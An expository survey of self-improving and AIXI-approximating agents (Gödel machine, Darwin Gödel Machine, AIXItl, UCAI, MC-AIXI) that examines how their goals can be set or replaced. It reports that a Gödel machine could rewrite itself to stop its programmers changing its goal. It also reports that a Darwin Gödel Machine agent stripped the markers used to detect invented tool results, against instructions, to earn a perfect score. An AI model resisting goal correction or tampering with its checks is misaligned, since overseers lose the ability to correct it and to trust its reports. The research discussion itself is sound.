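This still allows some rewrites. In an example from Schmidhuber, the initial solver goes through a long set-up phase when it could be getting a reward for each press of a lever. Suppose that each press always gives the maximum reward. Any delay then loses reward that even the best possible program couldn't recover later, so the machine can prove that it should start pressing now. But probably only a small fraction of useful rewrites beat the best conceivable result of waiting.

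### The utility function as an axiom

A Gödel machine accepts any utility function expressible in its formal language. Schmidhuber mentions functions that use the worst-case reward instead of the average, or the reward per unit of time. Before the machine starts, a programmer can replace the goal by editing the axioms that describe it.

After that it gets harder, because the utility function is part of the software the machine can rewrite. Schmidhuber argues that the machine can't switch to a bogus utility function that gives large rewards for nothing, because it must first prove that the switch is useful according to its present function. The same rule also protects the old goal from being replaced by a better one. If the machine could prove that its programmers were about to change its goal, and that a certain rewrite would stop them with little loss of utility, it would normally have a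 proof that it should make that rewrite.

The programmers may also be unable to find the goal in one place by then, because the machine may have replaced itself with a program that has no proof searcher or separate utility function and only acts in a way that suits the old goal. To change the goal, they would then have to restart the original software with a new axiom and lose the improvements.

Some goals also lead the machine to give up its intelligence. Schmidhuber notes that if the best policy is to repeat one rewarding action for ever, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

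Armstrong counts the Gödel machine among the computable variants that approximate AIXI, but the optimality theorem alone doesn't support that. Until it finds a proof, a Gödel machine is only as capable as the solver its programmers supplied. Schmidhuber suggests AIXItl as one possible solver, and in that case the argument depends on AIXItl.

### Attempts to build one

*Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an unfinished implementation of the Gödel machine. Steunebrink, a member of Schmidhuber's group, had built Sleight, a system in which a running program can inspect and change its own code and variables. On a desktop computer, the program could interrupt itself to do so about 50 million times a second. Steunebrink considered this part of the problem solved. The group was still working on a description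 of the system that the machine could use in proofs, and Steunebrink named Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle. It was also unclear how well existing theorem provers would handle proofs about running code that included the prover itself.

A more recent approach still requires proofs, but of a weaker claim. Amin (2026), in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, proposes that a language model suggest both a change and a proof, and that a small trusted program check the proof. Amin built an example with the proof checker Lean, in which a program can change the rules of the programming language it runs in. The checker accepts a change only with a proof that everything that worked before still gives the same result. It accepted a rule that treats "2 3 4" as a multiplication with the result 24, because this expression had no meaning before, and rejected a change that would have doubled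 every numerical result. Such a proof is much easier to find than a target theorem, but it shows only that the change preserves existing results, not that it is useful for some goal.

### Tests instead of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) dropped the proofs altogether in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. They argue that most changes to an AI system cannot in practice be proved beneficial. For example, a new tool might help a language model or confuse it, and the only way to find out is to try it.

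Their system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of a language model and some Python code. The code lets the model run commands and edit files. The model itself, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in most of the experiments, stays the same throughout, and the agent changes only the code around it. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
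2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on coding tasks, and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

New agents first get 10 tasks, and the more promising ones get more, up to 200. Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of problems in existing Python software, and Polyglot of programming exercises in several languages. They also ran versions with parts of the design removed:

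| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Initial agent makes all the changes | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always changes the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always changes the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

Most of the improvement on SWE-bench didn't require self-improvement in the strict sense. The score still rose by 19 points when the initial agent made all the changes, compared with 30 for the full system. The archive mattered more, because the best agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, and a system that kept only improvements would have discarded them.

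The best agent's score on Polyglot fell from 38.0% to 30.7% when Zhang and colleagues tested it on the whole benchmark, where the initial agent scored 14.2%. A drop is expected because they had chosen the best of many agents on 50 tasks, and some of its success was luck. The SWE-bench score may be slightly too high for the same reason.

The agents invented features that human programmers also use, such as replacing a single piece of text instead of a whole file, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best. Some of these features also helped other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the initial agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench tasks and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%. On Polyglot, however, the evolved agent gained only about one percentage point with either of two models other than the one it had evolved with.

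Several groups have since changed how the system chooses parents. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025, rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants instead of its own score. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) reports their theorem that, under certain assumptions, knowing this measure exactly would be enough to simulate a Gödel machine. In practice, the system can only estimate it from the descendants that exist so far. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that other systems, including Hyperagents, let the agent edit the procedure for making changes too.

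Scores have risen quickly. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists a score of 56.7% for Wang and colleagues' system on a set of 60 SWE-bench tasks, and 78.3% for a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues, which also reached 93.3% on Polyglot. But these systems use different language models, so we can't tell from the scores how much of the progress comes from better self-improvement.

### Goals that repeated trials can score

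In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the goal is the benchmark and its scoring function. Both are outside the code that the agents edit, as are the archive and the rule for choosing parents. The goal is therefore easier to find and replace than in a Gödel machine that has been running for a while.

In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the scoring function and left the rest of the system almost unchanged. Claude sometimes wrote out a fictitious use of a tool, with invented test results, instead of using the tool, and the new scoring function rewarded agents for preventing this. To detect these cases, the agent's code put special markers in the log whenever the model really used a tool, and the scoring function checked whether the model had copied the markers into its own text.

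After 150 rounds, one agent had reduced the problem and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another had a perfect score after two changes in its line of descent. It had removed the markers from the log, despite an instruction not to change them, so the model could still invent its test results but the scoring function could no longer detect this. The scoring function was hidden from the agents while they edited their code, and Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of cheating was more frequent when it was visible. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that a later system, AIDE², also keeps its evaluation hidden and accepts a rewrite only if the rewrite passes.

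A Gödel machine can exploit a badly written utility function in the same way, once it has proved that doing so would increase its expected utility. The two differ in which goals they can use. The Darwin Gödel Machine doesn't need a formal definition of success or any axioms about the world, but it needs a score for each new agent, and therefore many trials. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Slow checks are a problem, as they are for Levin search. If each check took twenty years, testing 80 agents two at a time would take 800 years. A goal such as preventing a nuclear war is unsuitable for another reason, since nobody can let a few dozen agents fail at it first. Researchers could test agents in a simulation, but that would improve the agents' scores in the simulation and not necessarily their ability to prevent a real war.

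The system also works best when progress toward its goal makes it better at changing its own code. Zhang and colleagues chose coding benchmarks because an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at modifying itself. An agent that gets better at writing poems wouldn't necessarily get better at programming, so its improvements might not build on one another. Systems that can edit their own procedure for making changes may depend less on this connection, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* reports that they made gains across different fields.

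The work a new goal requires depends on how similar it is to the old one. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot without further changes, almost as much as the 30.7% of the agent that had evolved on Polyglot. But the best Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the initial agent and 50.0% for the one that had evolved there. Moving the Polyglot agent to SWE-bench would require repeating most of the search.

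## AIXItl: the best provable program within a time and length limit

In 2000, Hutter introduced AIXI and AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. The letters $t$ and $l$ stand for limits on computing time per cycle and on program length. AIXItl runs many programs side by side, each of which outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward. It keeps only programs whose estimates are provably never too high, and in each cycle it takes the action with the highest estimate.

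AIXItl is also the first computable variant Armstrong names. Much of the argument from AIXI therefore depends on what AIXItl can do and which goals it can be given.

### A shorter list of environments

The simplest way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula and shorten its list of hypotheses. Hutter first considers a mixture of only those environment models $\rho$ that have at most $l$ bits and need at most $t$ steps:

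$$\xi^{tl} = \sum_{\rho\,:\;\ell(\rho)\le l,\; t(\rho)\le t} 2^{-\ell(\rho)}\,\rho.$$

Many useful problems fit within such limits, including most classification tasks. Others don't, because their environment takes too long to predict. Hutter's examples are strong opponents in strategic games and the chemistry of biomolecules.

The agent still has to plan, and for that it goes through every possible future. If there are $|A|$ possible actions and $|E|$ possible percepts, looking $h$ cycles ahead takes a time of

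$$O\big(|A|^h\,|E|^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t\big).$$

As with AIXI, planning time grows exponentially with the number of cycles planned ahead. With two actions and two percepts, each additional cycle makes the calculation four times as long.

Hutter's main objection is that the agent's performance guarantee is weak for the amount of computation it needs. The agent takes about $2^l$ times as long as one that already knows the environment and searches every future by brute force, and it is guaranteed to do well only in comparison with agents of that kind. A chess program that examines every continuation plays very badly, because it can look only a few moves ahead in a reasonable time. Comparable play would be useless if it took $2^l$ times as long. The agent also restarts its calculations in each cycle, whereas Hutter thinks that probably every AI system of practical interest reuses its earlier work.

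### Programs that estimate their own value

AIXItl therefore searches through policies instead of environments. A good chess program uses shortcuts to avoid examining most possible futures, and an agent that runs the program benefits from those shortcuts without having to discover them.

The difficulty is to tell which program is best. The ideal measure would be the reward that a program $p$ can expect under AIXI's prior, given the history $h$ so far:

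$$V_\xi^{p}(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-\ell(q)}\cdot(\text{future reward of } p \text{ in environment } q).$$

No algorithm can compute this exactly. Hutter's solution is to have each program output a number $w$ along with its action, as a claim about its own value. A program that always printed "one million" would then win every time, so AIXItl accepts only programs that satisfy a condition called VA, for "valid approximation":

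$$\mathrm{VA}(p):\quad w_p(h)\le V_\xi^{p}(h)\quad\text{for every history } h.$$

The claim may be too low but never too high. This must hold in every possible history, including those in which another program chose the earlier actions.

The value here is a weighted sum rather than an average because Hutter doesn't convert the weights into probabilities. Doing so would divide every program's value by the same number, so omitting this step doesn't change the ranking. In the earlier example with two buttons, the highest value a program may report is $2^{-10}$ (about 0.00098) if it presses left and $3\cdot 2^{-12}$ (about 0.00073) if it presses right, so left still ranks higher, by a ratio of four to three.

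A program can make a valid claim above zero by simulating some environments for a limited time and adding up the weighted rewards it finds. Since Hutter assumes that rewards are never negative, a longer simulation can only raise the total, so the unfinished total never overstates the value. With more time, such claims approach the best value that any policy can achieve, because that value is lower semicomputable. A program can also check its claim in each cycle and output 0 whenever it can't justify anything higher. Proving VA for such a program is easy, because the check is visible in its code.

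### How AIXItl chooses an action

The algorithm has a third limit, $l_P$, on the length of proofs. It begins with a setup phase, which it goes through only once:

1. Generate every string of $l_P$ bits and check whether it is a valid proof of VA($p$) for some program $p$. Put each such program on a list.
2. Remove the programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Add a timer to the rest. If a program doesn't finish within $t$ steps in some cycle, the timer stops it, sets its claim to 0 and picks an arbitrary action for it.

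It then repeats three steps for as long as it runs:

4. Run every program on the list, letting each continue from its work in the previous cycle.
5. Carry out the action of the program with the highest claim.
6. Read the next percept and pass it to all the programs.

Suppose three programs are on the list. One outputs left with a claim of 0.3, and another outputs right with a claim of 0.2. The third would output right with a claim of 0.6, but it needs slightly more than $t$ steps, so its claim becomes 0. AIXItl goes left because 0.3 is the highest remaining claim.

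*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's first long paper on the subject, compares AIXItl to a person who thinks of several reactions, estimates the consequences of each and picks the best. Unlike AIXItl, people don't insist on rigorous proofs or search for them by trying every string.

### The theorem and its costs

Hutter proved that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program that has at most $l$ bits, needs at most $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of VA($p$) of at most $l_P$ bits. The table gives the computation times for $l = 100$ bits, $t = 10^6$ steps and $l_P = 1{,}000$ bits on a machine that does $10^{18}$ steps a second, with the unknown constant factors set to 1.

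| | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Size of AIXItl | $O(\log(l\cdot t\cdot l_P))$ | About 37 bits for the three limits, plus fixed code |
| Setup, once | $O(l_P^2\cdot 2^{l_P})$ | About 3 × 10²⁸¹ years |
| Each cycle | $O(2^l\cdot t)$ | About 4 × 10¹⁰ years |

The last figure comes from running up to $2^{100}$ programs, or about $1.3\times10^{30}$, for a million steps each. Those $1.3\times10^{36}$ steps would take $1.3\times10^{18}$ seconds, so AIXItl would need about three times the age of the universe to choose one action. To choose an action every second on the same machine, AIXItl could only use programs of up to about 40 bits, the length of five characters of text.

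The setup takes even longer because a proof about a program has to mention the program and is normally much longer. Even if proofs of 200 bits were enough, the setup would take about $2\times10^{39}$ years.

Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, presents AIXItl as only a first step, not a practical design, and expects that removing the factor $2^l$ without giving up universality will be very difficult. He suggests replacing blind enumeration with heuristic search, genetic algorithms or better theorem provers. He also notes that people have used Levin search successfully despite a similar factor, so AIXItl might work in toy environments.

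### What "more intelligent" means here

The theorem compares programs by their claims rather than by the rewards they receive. One program counts as effectively more intelligent than another if its claim is at least as high in every history. AIXItl meets this standard because it always adopts the highest claim on its list.

A valid claim gives some information about reward, because the program's true value is at least as high. But that value assumes that the program stays in control, and AIXItl may replace it in the next cycle. Suppose a program with a valid claim of 0.5 starts a plan that pays off after five cycles. In the third cycle, it can't justify a positive bound within the time limit, so its claim drops to 0. AIXItl then switches to a program with a claim of 0.1 and abandons the plan, even if finishing it would have been much better.

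Hutter mentions a related limitation, which is that the programs have to continue strategies that other programs began. This is hard in the middle of a chess game, for example. Switching to a better player between games is easy, so this is probably not a problem when the agent's task consists of separate episodes.

The most important limitation is that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their actions with high claims. An excellent chess program that outputs a claim of 0 with every move satisfies VA, so it can be on the list, but AIXItl will ignore it whenever a mediocre program validly claims 0.001. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program can find good actions without any process of justification. But that justification might not translate into a bound on expected reward, at least not in a reasonable time. A chess player may have good reasons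 for a sacrifice without being able to express them as a number, let alone one that holds under the universal prior.

Other programs never overstate their value but have no proof of this, or only a proof longer than $l_P$. There is some reason to expect that very capable programs will lack a short enough proof. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* argues that elegant and highly general constructive theories of prediction don't exist, and that developing very general predictors must at some point rely mainly on experiments. AIXItl can't use a program if the only evidence for it is that it has worked well so far.

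The remaining limitation Hutter describes is the amount of computation AIXItl needs, which also rules out some tasks that AIXI could do easily. His example is decrypting messages protected by RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can factor a large public number. A short program can factor the number by trying every divisor, and AIXI doesn't count how long that takes. AIXItl needs a program that finds the factors within its time limit or already contains one of them. A factor of a 2,048-bit number has about 1,000 bits, so for a program to contain one, $l$ would have to be about ten times as large as in the example above. A person could easily set up the rewards for this task, but AIXItl would have no realistic chance of earning them.

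### When the proof search finds nothing

Jan Leike shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that the list of programs can even be empty. The construction uses a program that derives consequences of the proof system's axioms one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, this program runs forever.

Leike then modifies the universal computer on which AIXItl's programs run. In cycle $k$, the computer first runs the contradiction-finder for $k$ steps. If the contradiction-finder halts within those steps, the computer outputs a claimed value of 2, which is invalid because Leike scales all values to be at most 1. Otherwise it runs the program as usual. Since the contradiction-finder never halts, the modified computer behaves exactly like the original. But a proof of VA for any program would imply that the contradiction-finder never halts, and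 therefore that the axioms are consistent. By Gödel's theorem, consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so the list stays empty for all values of $t$, $l$ and $l_P$.

Nobody would build such a computer for practical use. On an ordinary computer, programs with safe claims do have proofs. The example matters mostly for the question of whether AIXItl approaches AIXI as its time and length limits grow. Hutter expected it would, "in some sense", but Leike's example shows that it doesn't always. Wyeth and Hutter cite a proof of convergence from a textbook, *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, and add that it depends on the strength of the proof system. So Armstrong's statement that computable variants approximate AIXI needs a condition for AIXItl.

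Leike calls AIXItl "needlessly complicated" and recommends a simpler method, which is to run the program described earlier, whose choices eventually settle on ones nearly as good as AIXI's, and take its current choice after a fixed time. This gives a computable agent that approaches AIXI as the time increases. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends another version, reflective AIXI, which also has an algorithm that can be stopped at any time. The advantage of AIXItl over the simpler method is that it gives a guaranteed minimum for the value of the program it follows.

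### Katayama's variants without a length limit

*Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) goes back to the mixture of environments and makes it computable without limiting the length of the programs. The resulting agent is UCAI, short for "Unlimited Computable AI".

An environment program might run forever, so Katayama writes environments in a language in which every program finishes, such as a typed lambda calculus. These languages can't express every computable function, but they can simulate an ordinary program up to any given time limit. Katayama argues that this is enough for modelling the world, since it is unreasonable to expect a physical process to complete an unlimited calculation within one cycle.

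The mixture still contains infinitely many programs, but long programs have small weights, so they affect only the later digits of an action's value. Suppose the programs up to a certain length contribute 0.52 to the value of going left and 0.48 to the value of going right, and all longer programs together can add at most 0.01 to either. The agent can then go left without running the longer programs. Katayama proves that an algorithm can calculate the value of each action to any precision, and that each digit is final once produced. This is stronger than computability in the limit, where any guess may still change.

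Ties remain a problem, as they are for AIXI. Katayama breaks them by reducing the weight of each program by a tiny random fraction, for instance at most $2^{-64}$. With probability 1, the agent then always reaches a decision. If there is a deadline, it can choose at random among the actions that look best on the digits calculated so far.

UCAI covers more environments than the mixture that Hutter discarded, but this doesn't establish the title's claim that these variants are more powerful than AIXItl. Katayama treats $t$ and $l$ as limits on environment programs, as in that mixture. In Hutter's AIXItl they limit policies, and the value in VA($p$) covers all computable environments, however long their programs.

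UCAI isn't practical either. It keeps AIXI's planning formula, which considers all possible futures. If the values of two actions differ only in the fortieth binary digit, UCAI may have to run about a trillion programs to tell them apart. The survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) concludes that UCAI has the same problem with computing time as AIXItl.

### Replacing the reward with another utility function

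As with AIXI, one can change the source of the rewards without changing the agent. VA($p$) covers every computable environment, so the programs on the list remain valid whatever the rewards are for.

To give AIXItl a utility function $u$ instead, one replaces the future reward in $V_\xi^p$ with the utility of the resulting history. The condition becomes

$$\mathrm{VA}_u(p):\quad w_p(h)\le V_{\xi,u}^{p}(h)\quad\text{for every history } h.$$

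This is the goal parameter. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same, except for the default claim given to any program that runs out of time. AIXItl sets this claim to 0, which is safe only if no utility is negative. If every utility is zero or negative, 0 is the highest possible claim, and AIXItl will choose a program that failed to finish over one with a valid claim of −1. Using the lowest possible utility as the default fixes this.

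The value should be lower semicomputable, so that programs can make valid claims that approach it. This is harder to ensure, but Wyeth and Hutter prove that it holds if $u$ is continuous, nonnegative and lower semicomputable, and if a history that breaks off counts as its worst possible continuation.

Negative utilities can destroy this property when the end of a history counts as the agent's death. Suppose an agent loses one point for each of 100 vases that breaks. A program simulates an environment in which two vases break, and then no further percept appears. If the simulated environment never produces another percept, the correct total is −2. But waiting can't establish this, since another percept might still arrive and the other 98 vases might break. A claim based only on the simulation therefore has to stay at −100 to avoid overstating the total. In some cases there may be a proof that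 no further percept will arrive, but no method finds one in every case.

UCAI doesn't have this problem because all its environment programs keep producing percepts. Katayama proves that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. Reversing the sign of every reward and then adding a constant to make them all positive therefore gives the agent the opposite goal, and the algorithm can still calculate its values just as precisely.

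### A goal that defeats the proofs

Some goals satisfy all these mathematical conditions and still make AIXItl useless. Suppose an agent has two buttons, and its utility function is:

- 1 if it presses left in the first cycle and the contradiction-finder from Leike's example never halts
- 0 otherwise.

If the axioms are consistent, the contradiction-finder never halts, and the agent gets a utility of 1 simply by pressing left.

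Suppose the proof system could prove VA$_u$ for a program that has a claim above 0 in some history. The system can also prove what the program outputs in that history by working through its steps. It could then prove that the program's value is above 0, which means that some history has a utility of 1 and therefore that the contradiction-finder never halts. This would prove the system's own consistency, which is impossible if the system is consistent. Every program on the list must therefore have a claim of 0 in every history.

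The list has at least one program, because it is easy to prove that a claim of 0 is never too high. It can include programs that press left and programs that press right, all tied at 0. Hutter suggests settling ties by alphabetical order, so the agent's action depends on how the programs are spelled, and the agent gets nothing if the winner presses right.

Hutter's theorem still holds, because no program with a proof has a higher claimed value than AIXItl. The goal is in the right place in the algorithm, but the agent has no competence at achieving it. AIXI with the same utility function would press left, because its formula uses the true value of each action and needs no proof.

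AIXItl's choice also depends on how the utility function is defined, whereas AIXI's depends only on the function itself. The definition "1 if the agent presses left in the first cycle, and 0 otherwise" gives every history the same utility as the earlier definition, but it has short proofs, and with sufficiently large limits AIXItl will press left.

The limits on time and length can have a similar effect with more ordinary goals than the consistency of the agent's axioms. Suppose that $u$ uses a neural network with a million parameters to judge from camera images how healthy a forest is. A program of 100 bits can't contain the network. Even if the designers supply it as a subroutine, a single evaluation might take $10^9$ steps, while the program has $10^6$ steps per cycle. The program could spread the work over a thousand cycles, or there might be a short proof of some useful fact about the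 network. Otherwise its claims stay at 0. With a reward, the evaluation happens in the environment and the program only has to read a number.

The failure comes from AIXItl's reliance on proofs, and other approximations may avoid it. Leike's simpler method could run the contradiction-finder for as long as time permits, assume for the moment that it won't halt, and press left. So the example doesn't refute Armstrong's argument as a whole. But it counts against the stronger wording in Armstrong's earlier draft, that such methods work for whatever utility function one plugs in, because AIXItl accepts the function but may do no better than chance.

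As with Hutter's fastest algorithm, replacing the goal makes the list of programs useless, so AIXItl has to repeat the setup, which takes another $3\times10^{281}$ years in the example above. Some facts about the environments would be useful for both goals, but AIXItl generates proofs blindly and cannot reuse those facts.

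## Monte Carlo AIXI with context-tree weighting: the version that was built

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2011) describes a working version of AIXI that runs on an ordinary workstation and took at most about 13 seconds to choose an action in tests. The agent is known as MC-AIXI, after "Monte Carlo", the usual name for methods that rely on random samples. It keeps the structure of AIXI's formula and replaces the two parts that take too much computation. Context-tree weighting (CTW), a method from data compression, replaces the mixture of all programs. A search procedure called ρUCT, which samples some possible futures at random, replaces the search through all of them. MC-AIXI doesn't search for proofs, as AIXItl does.

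### Averaging over trees instead of programs

MC-AIXI encodes its history as a string of bits and predicts one bit at a time. Its hypotheses are prediction suffix trees, which are rules that give a probability for the next bit based on the most recent bits, up to a maximum of $D$. In an example from Veness and colleagues, the next bit is 1 with probability 0.1 if the last bit was 1. If the last bit was 0, the probability depends on the bit before it, and is 0.3 if that bit was 1 and 0.5 if it was 0.

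The agent has to learn both the probabilities and the shape of the tree. For the probabilities, it counts what has followed each context. If a context has been followed by $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, the Krichevsky–Trofimov (KT) estimator gives the probability that the next bit is 1 as

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}.$$

In a new context, the estimated probability that the next bit is 1 starts at 1/2. It is 1/4 after a single 0, and about 0.86 after nine 1s and one 0.

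For the shape, CTW averages the predictions of all trees up to depth $D$. A tree's description uses one bit per node to record whether the tree branches there, except at depth $D$, where it can't branch. A tree whose description takes $k$ bits gets a weight of $2^{-k}$, so trees with shorter descriptions get more weight, as shorter programs do in the universal prior.

There are only five trees of depth 2 or less, so one can work out a prediction by hand. Suppose the history is 100. The first two bits serve as the initial context, so the only data is the third bit, a 0 that followed 10. The next bit will follow 00. A tree that uses at most the last bit of these contexts treats them as the same and predicts a 1 with probability 1/4, while a tree that also uses the bit before it treats 00 as a new context and predicts a 1 with probability 1/2.

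| Tree | Weight | Probability of a 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores all earlier bits | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Looks at the last bit only | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Looks at a second bit only if the last was 1 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| Looks at a second bit only if the last was 0 | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| Always looks at two bits | 1/8 | 1/2 |

The third bit hasn't changed the weights, because every tree gave it a probability of 1/2. The weighted average is 5/16.

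Listing the trees soon becomes impossible. There are 26 of them at depth 3, 677 at depth 4 and about $10^{181}$ at depth 10. CTW gets exactly the same average from a recursion. It stores the counts for every context $n$ and calculates $P_{kt}^n$, the probability that the KT estimator would have given to all the bits seen in that context. It then combines these probabilities from the deepest contexts upwards:

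$$P_w^n = \tfrac12 P_{kt}^n + \tfrac12 P_w^{n0} P_w^{n1}.$$

The first term covers the trees that stop at $n$, and the second covers those that branch there. At depth $D$, $P_w^n$ equals $P_{kt}^n$.

Suppose the fourth bit is 1. The two deepest contexts in which the last bit was 0 have now recorded one bit each, so each has a probability of 1/2. The context above them has recorded a 0 and then a 1, and the KT estimator gives that sequence a probability of $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac14 = \tfrac18$. Its weighted probability is therefore $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{3}{16}$. The context in which the last bit was 1 has recorded nothing, so its probability is 1. The root's weighted probability is $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac18 + \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac{3}{16}\cdot 1 = \tfrac{5}{32}$. It was 1/2 before the fourth bit, so the probability that the fourth bit is 1 is 5/32 divided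 by 1/2, which is 5/16, as in the table.

Each new bit affects only the contexts on one path through the tree, so the computation per bit grows linearly with $D$. At depth 10, CTW updates 11 nodes to average over $10^{181}$ trees. The method is still in use. *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) applies it to text with $D = 20$, a context of two and a half characters.

Veness and colleagues adapted CTW for an agent in two ways. Actions go into the history, but the agent doesn't predict them, since it chooses them. Each bit of the percept, including the bits that encode the reward, has its own tree.

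"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" proves that the predictions converge if the next percept depends in a fixed way on a limited number of recent cycles and the tree's depth $D$ is large enough to cover them. Many simple environments don't meet this condition. If an environment gives a reward every thousandth cycle and nothing else changes, a short program describes it, so AIXI would learn it quickly, but a context tree would have to be deep enough to cover the last thousand cycles.

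### Planning with random playouts

The agent also needs a way to plan that takes less computation. In the version of Pac-Man that Veness and colleagues used, an action takes 2 bits and a percept takes 24, so there are up to $2^{104}$, or about $2\times10^{31}$, possible futures over the next four cycles. ρUCT samples a few hundred or a few thousand of them.

It builds a search tree that starts from the present and grows with each simulation:

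1. At each of the agent's turns, a selection rule picks an action. At each of the environment's turns, the procedure draws a percept at random from CTW's predictions.
2. When the simulation reaches a point that no earlier one has visited, the procedure adds that point to the search tree.
3. It continues with random actions, still drawing percepts from CTW, until it is $m$ cycles ahead of the present. This is the horizon.
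4. It adds up the rewards and updates the average at every point the simulation passed through.

The selection rule picks the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

Here $\hat V(ha)$ is the average total reward after taking $a$ in history $h$, and $T$ counts visits. The lowest and highest possible rewards are $\alpha$ and $\beta$, so dividing by $m(\beta-\alpha)$ puts the averages of different tasks on a common scale. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried. Suppose that after 100 visits the search has tried one action 90 times, with a scaled average of 0.6, and another 10 times, with a scaled average of 0.4. If $C = 1$, their scores are about 0.83 and 1.08, so the search tries the second action next. If $C = 0.1$, the scores are about 0.62 and 0.47, so it tries the first.

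When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average. With enough simulations, the averages converge to the values that a full search up to the horizon would give, as long as the predictions are right. During each simulation, the program updates CTW on the simulated percepts so that the agent can take into account what it would learn from an action. The program reverses these updates afterwards.

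AIXI explores whenever it expects the information to increase its later reward. MC-AIXI plans only a few cycles ahead, which is often not far enough to include that reward. Veness and colleagues therefore had it act randomly in at least 90% of cycles at first, and less and less often as it learned.

### From the cheese maze to Pac-Man

"A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation" tests MC-AIXI on eight small tasks whose best possible scores are known. In the cheese maze, a mouse looks for cheese but sees only which neighbouring cells are walls, so several places look alike. In Tiger, one door hides gold and the other a tiger. The agent can give up 1 point to listen, which gives the right answer 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, it must also stand up before it can open a door, but it can hear the tiger only while sitting. Kuhn poker is played with three cards.

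After a learning period, Veness and colleagues turned off random exploration and measured the average reward over 5,000 cycles. The table gives the resources that MC-AIXI needed to come close to the best possible score. The last column shows the results of replacing ρUCT with a simpler planner, which runs random playouts after each possible first action and builds no search tree.

| Task | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Time per action | Average reward | With the simpler planner |
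|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 s | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 s | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 s | 3.97 | −0.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 s | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 s | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 s | 0.25 | 0.20 |
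| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 s | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The best possible average in Kuhn poker is 1/18, or about 0.056, which rounds to the agent's score. In rock-paper-scissors, the best possible average is 0.25, which MC-AIXI reached. The opponent plays at random, except that it always plays rock again after winning with rock. The best strategy is to play scissors until the opponent wins with rock, which takes three rounds on average with an expected total score of zero, and then play paper for a certain win. This earns one point every four rounds on average.

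The simpler planner did almost as well on most of the tasks, so good predictions mattered more than deep planning. The clear exception is Extended Tiger, where it scored −0.97, roughly what an agent would get by only listening.

MC-AIXI matched or beat two other learning agents on all eight tasks. One of them, Active-LZ, also comes with a proof that it eventually does as well as possible in similar environments, but it learned much more slowly than MC-AIXI. It couldn't play tic-tac-toe in a reasonable time because it has to list every possible percept in each cycle. The other, U-Tree, did well on most tasks but became too slow for long runs. The comparison with U-Tree is less certain because no public program for it existed, so Veness and colleagues had to write their own.

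Pac-Man was much harder, with about $10^{60}$ possible states. The agent couldn't see the maze and received only 16 bits per cycle, which encoded adjacent walls, ghosts and food in its line of sight, the smell of nearby food, and whether a power pill was active. Its average reward rose over 250,000 cycles, and running more simulations raised it further, though the best possible score is unknown. The agent learned to avoid walls, find food and run from ghosts, but it sometimes behaved erratically in long, empty corridors.

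Veness and colleagues also mention that the agent hadn't learned to chase ghosts after eating a power pill. But their list of rewards includes nothing for catching a ghost, so the agent may have had no reason to chase them.

### A test made of random programs

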